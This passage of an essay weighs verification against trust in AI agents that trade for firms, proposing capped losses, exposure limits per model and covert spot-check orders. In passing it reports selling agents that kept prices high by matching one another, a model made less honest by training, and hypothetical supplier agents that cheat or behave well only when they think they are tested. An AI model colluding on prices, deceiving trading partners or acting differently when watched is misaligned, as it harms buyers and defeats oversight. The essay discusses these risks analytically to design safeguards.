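If an agent attempts something above its current tier, the platform stops it until it passes the stricter checks. This is sensible because it uses expensive checks where mistakes would do the most harm. But calling it "trustless" is misleading, because an agent takes a stranger's word at T0 and relies on chip makers, validators and insurers at T2. Hu and Rong themselves say that limiting what an agent can do shifts trust to the framework that enforces the limits.

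The tiers also depend on how much harm an action could do, not on how well anyone can check it. Medical advice belongs in the top tier, but no proof can establish that it is good. The patient's main protection is a licensed professional and an organization that accepts liability, so the trust is institutional.

ARIA separates coordination between agents from the alignment of each agent with its user. It believes researchers can start making progress on coordination "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". That is plausible for exchanges that a program can settle, such as a payment that depends on a laboratory report, because two agents willing to cheat each other can still trade safely if the program prevents them from cheating.

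The separation is less convincing inside each firm. ARIA also says that agents must be aligned with their users' preferences to represent them faithfully. If the buying agent's preferences differ from the manufacturer's, a secure contract will make a bad deal harder for the manufacturer to escape. Firms can replace trust in the other side's agent with verification long before they can do the same for their own.

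Some developers train models for good conduct, as Anthropic does with its constitution. A good disposition guides a model even in situations nobody has written a test for, and it costs nothing extra per order. But a flaw in that disposition can affect every copy of the model, and training for one virtue can damage another, as Anthropic found when its training against swindlers made a model less honest. The developer also has better evidence about a model than any trading partner does, because it can examine the training data and the model's internal workings. It could share some of this evidence or insure buyers against misconduct, though it has an interest in making its model look good.

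Anthropic also makes a different argument, based on human institutions. Markets combine information that many people hold separately, and reputation discourages manipulation. In peer review, an editor can weigh an author's claims against a reviewer's objections. According to Anthropic, these institutions change the incentives around communication so that someone catches and corrects misplaced trust or doubt, without making people "individually better judges of truth".

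The argument from verification considers only two options, checking an agent and trusting its disposition. Courts offer a third, because a court can decide after the event that any reasonable supplier would have mentioned the sea air, even though the contract didn't. The parties don't have to foresee the problem, and the supplier has a reason to warn the buyer even if it doesn't care about them.

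But such institutions depend on the judges being fair, and correction comes too late for someone on a balcony. They can also fail in new ways when agents use them. Markets are supposed to bring high prices down, yet Anthropic's own selling agents kept prices up by matching one another's. Anthropic doesn't think institutions alone will be enough. It calls for redesigned systems and also for environments that would teach agents the habits human societies developed over a long time.

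### Verifying what is possible and trusting for the rest

A reasonable compromise is to verify whatever the parties can specify, limit the possible loss, and rely on disposition only for what remains. In the example with three unlisted defects per hundred orders, the metal test catches the seven listed ones. If a guarantor then refunds the price of bad parts, the loss from an unlisted defect falls from 80 to 30, and the average loss per order falls from 2.4 to 0.9.

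The refund also lowers the threshold for accepting from 80% to 60%, so the buying agent may need only a rough impression of the supplier's character.

*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* describes a similar procedure. An agent first decides from past dealings whether another agent is dependable enough to work with, then decides how often to check on its progress. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) supports occasional checking with a mathematical model of repeated games, in which trusting a partner means monitoring it less often. Strategies that used this kind of trust evolved in a wide range of games and promoted cooperation. They helped most when the temptation to defect was large, and they helped in every type of game if the players made a moderate number of mistakes.

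The model doesn't settle how agents should treat strangers, because its players meet repeatedly and their strategies are far simpler than a language model's. A supplier that plans to disappear after one large fraud would benefit from a partner that had learned to monitor less. The compromise protects against such a supplier only if the limit on losses stays in place no matter how good the supplier's record becomes.

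Besides limiting its possible loss on each order, the manufacturer should also limit how much it has at risk with any one model, as a bank limits its lending to any one industry. Suppose it has 200 orders open with different suppliers whose agents all run on the same model, and it could lose at most 30 on each. If an attacker finds a prompt that works on that model, the manufacturer could lose 6,000 in an afternoon.

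The buying agent also needs evidence about the disposition it will rely on, which it can't get by testing constantly. It could accept some batches without inspection, keep a few brackets from each, and have the laboratory test them a month later. If forty such batches turn out good, the beta formula puts the chance that the next one is good at 0.98. The supplier can't easily recognize these batches as tests, because they are real orders. To stop the supplier from behaving well only on small batches, the buying agent should vary their size within the limit on losses. Because a careful cheat would economize on qualities that the contract doesn't mention, humans should occasionally examine those.

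For some work, checks cover almost nothing that matters. If an engineering firm's agent recommends a bracket for a balcony, the manufacturer can verify the arithmetic but not whether the agent considered everything that could go wrong, and a refund would not make up for a collapse. Evidence about the dispositions of current agents is too weak to justify relying on them when the risk is that high, so a qualified engineer who is accountable for the result should make the decision.
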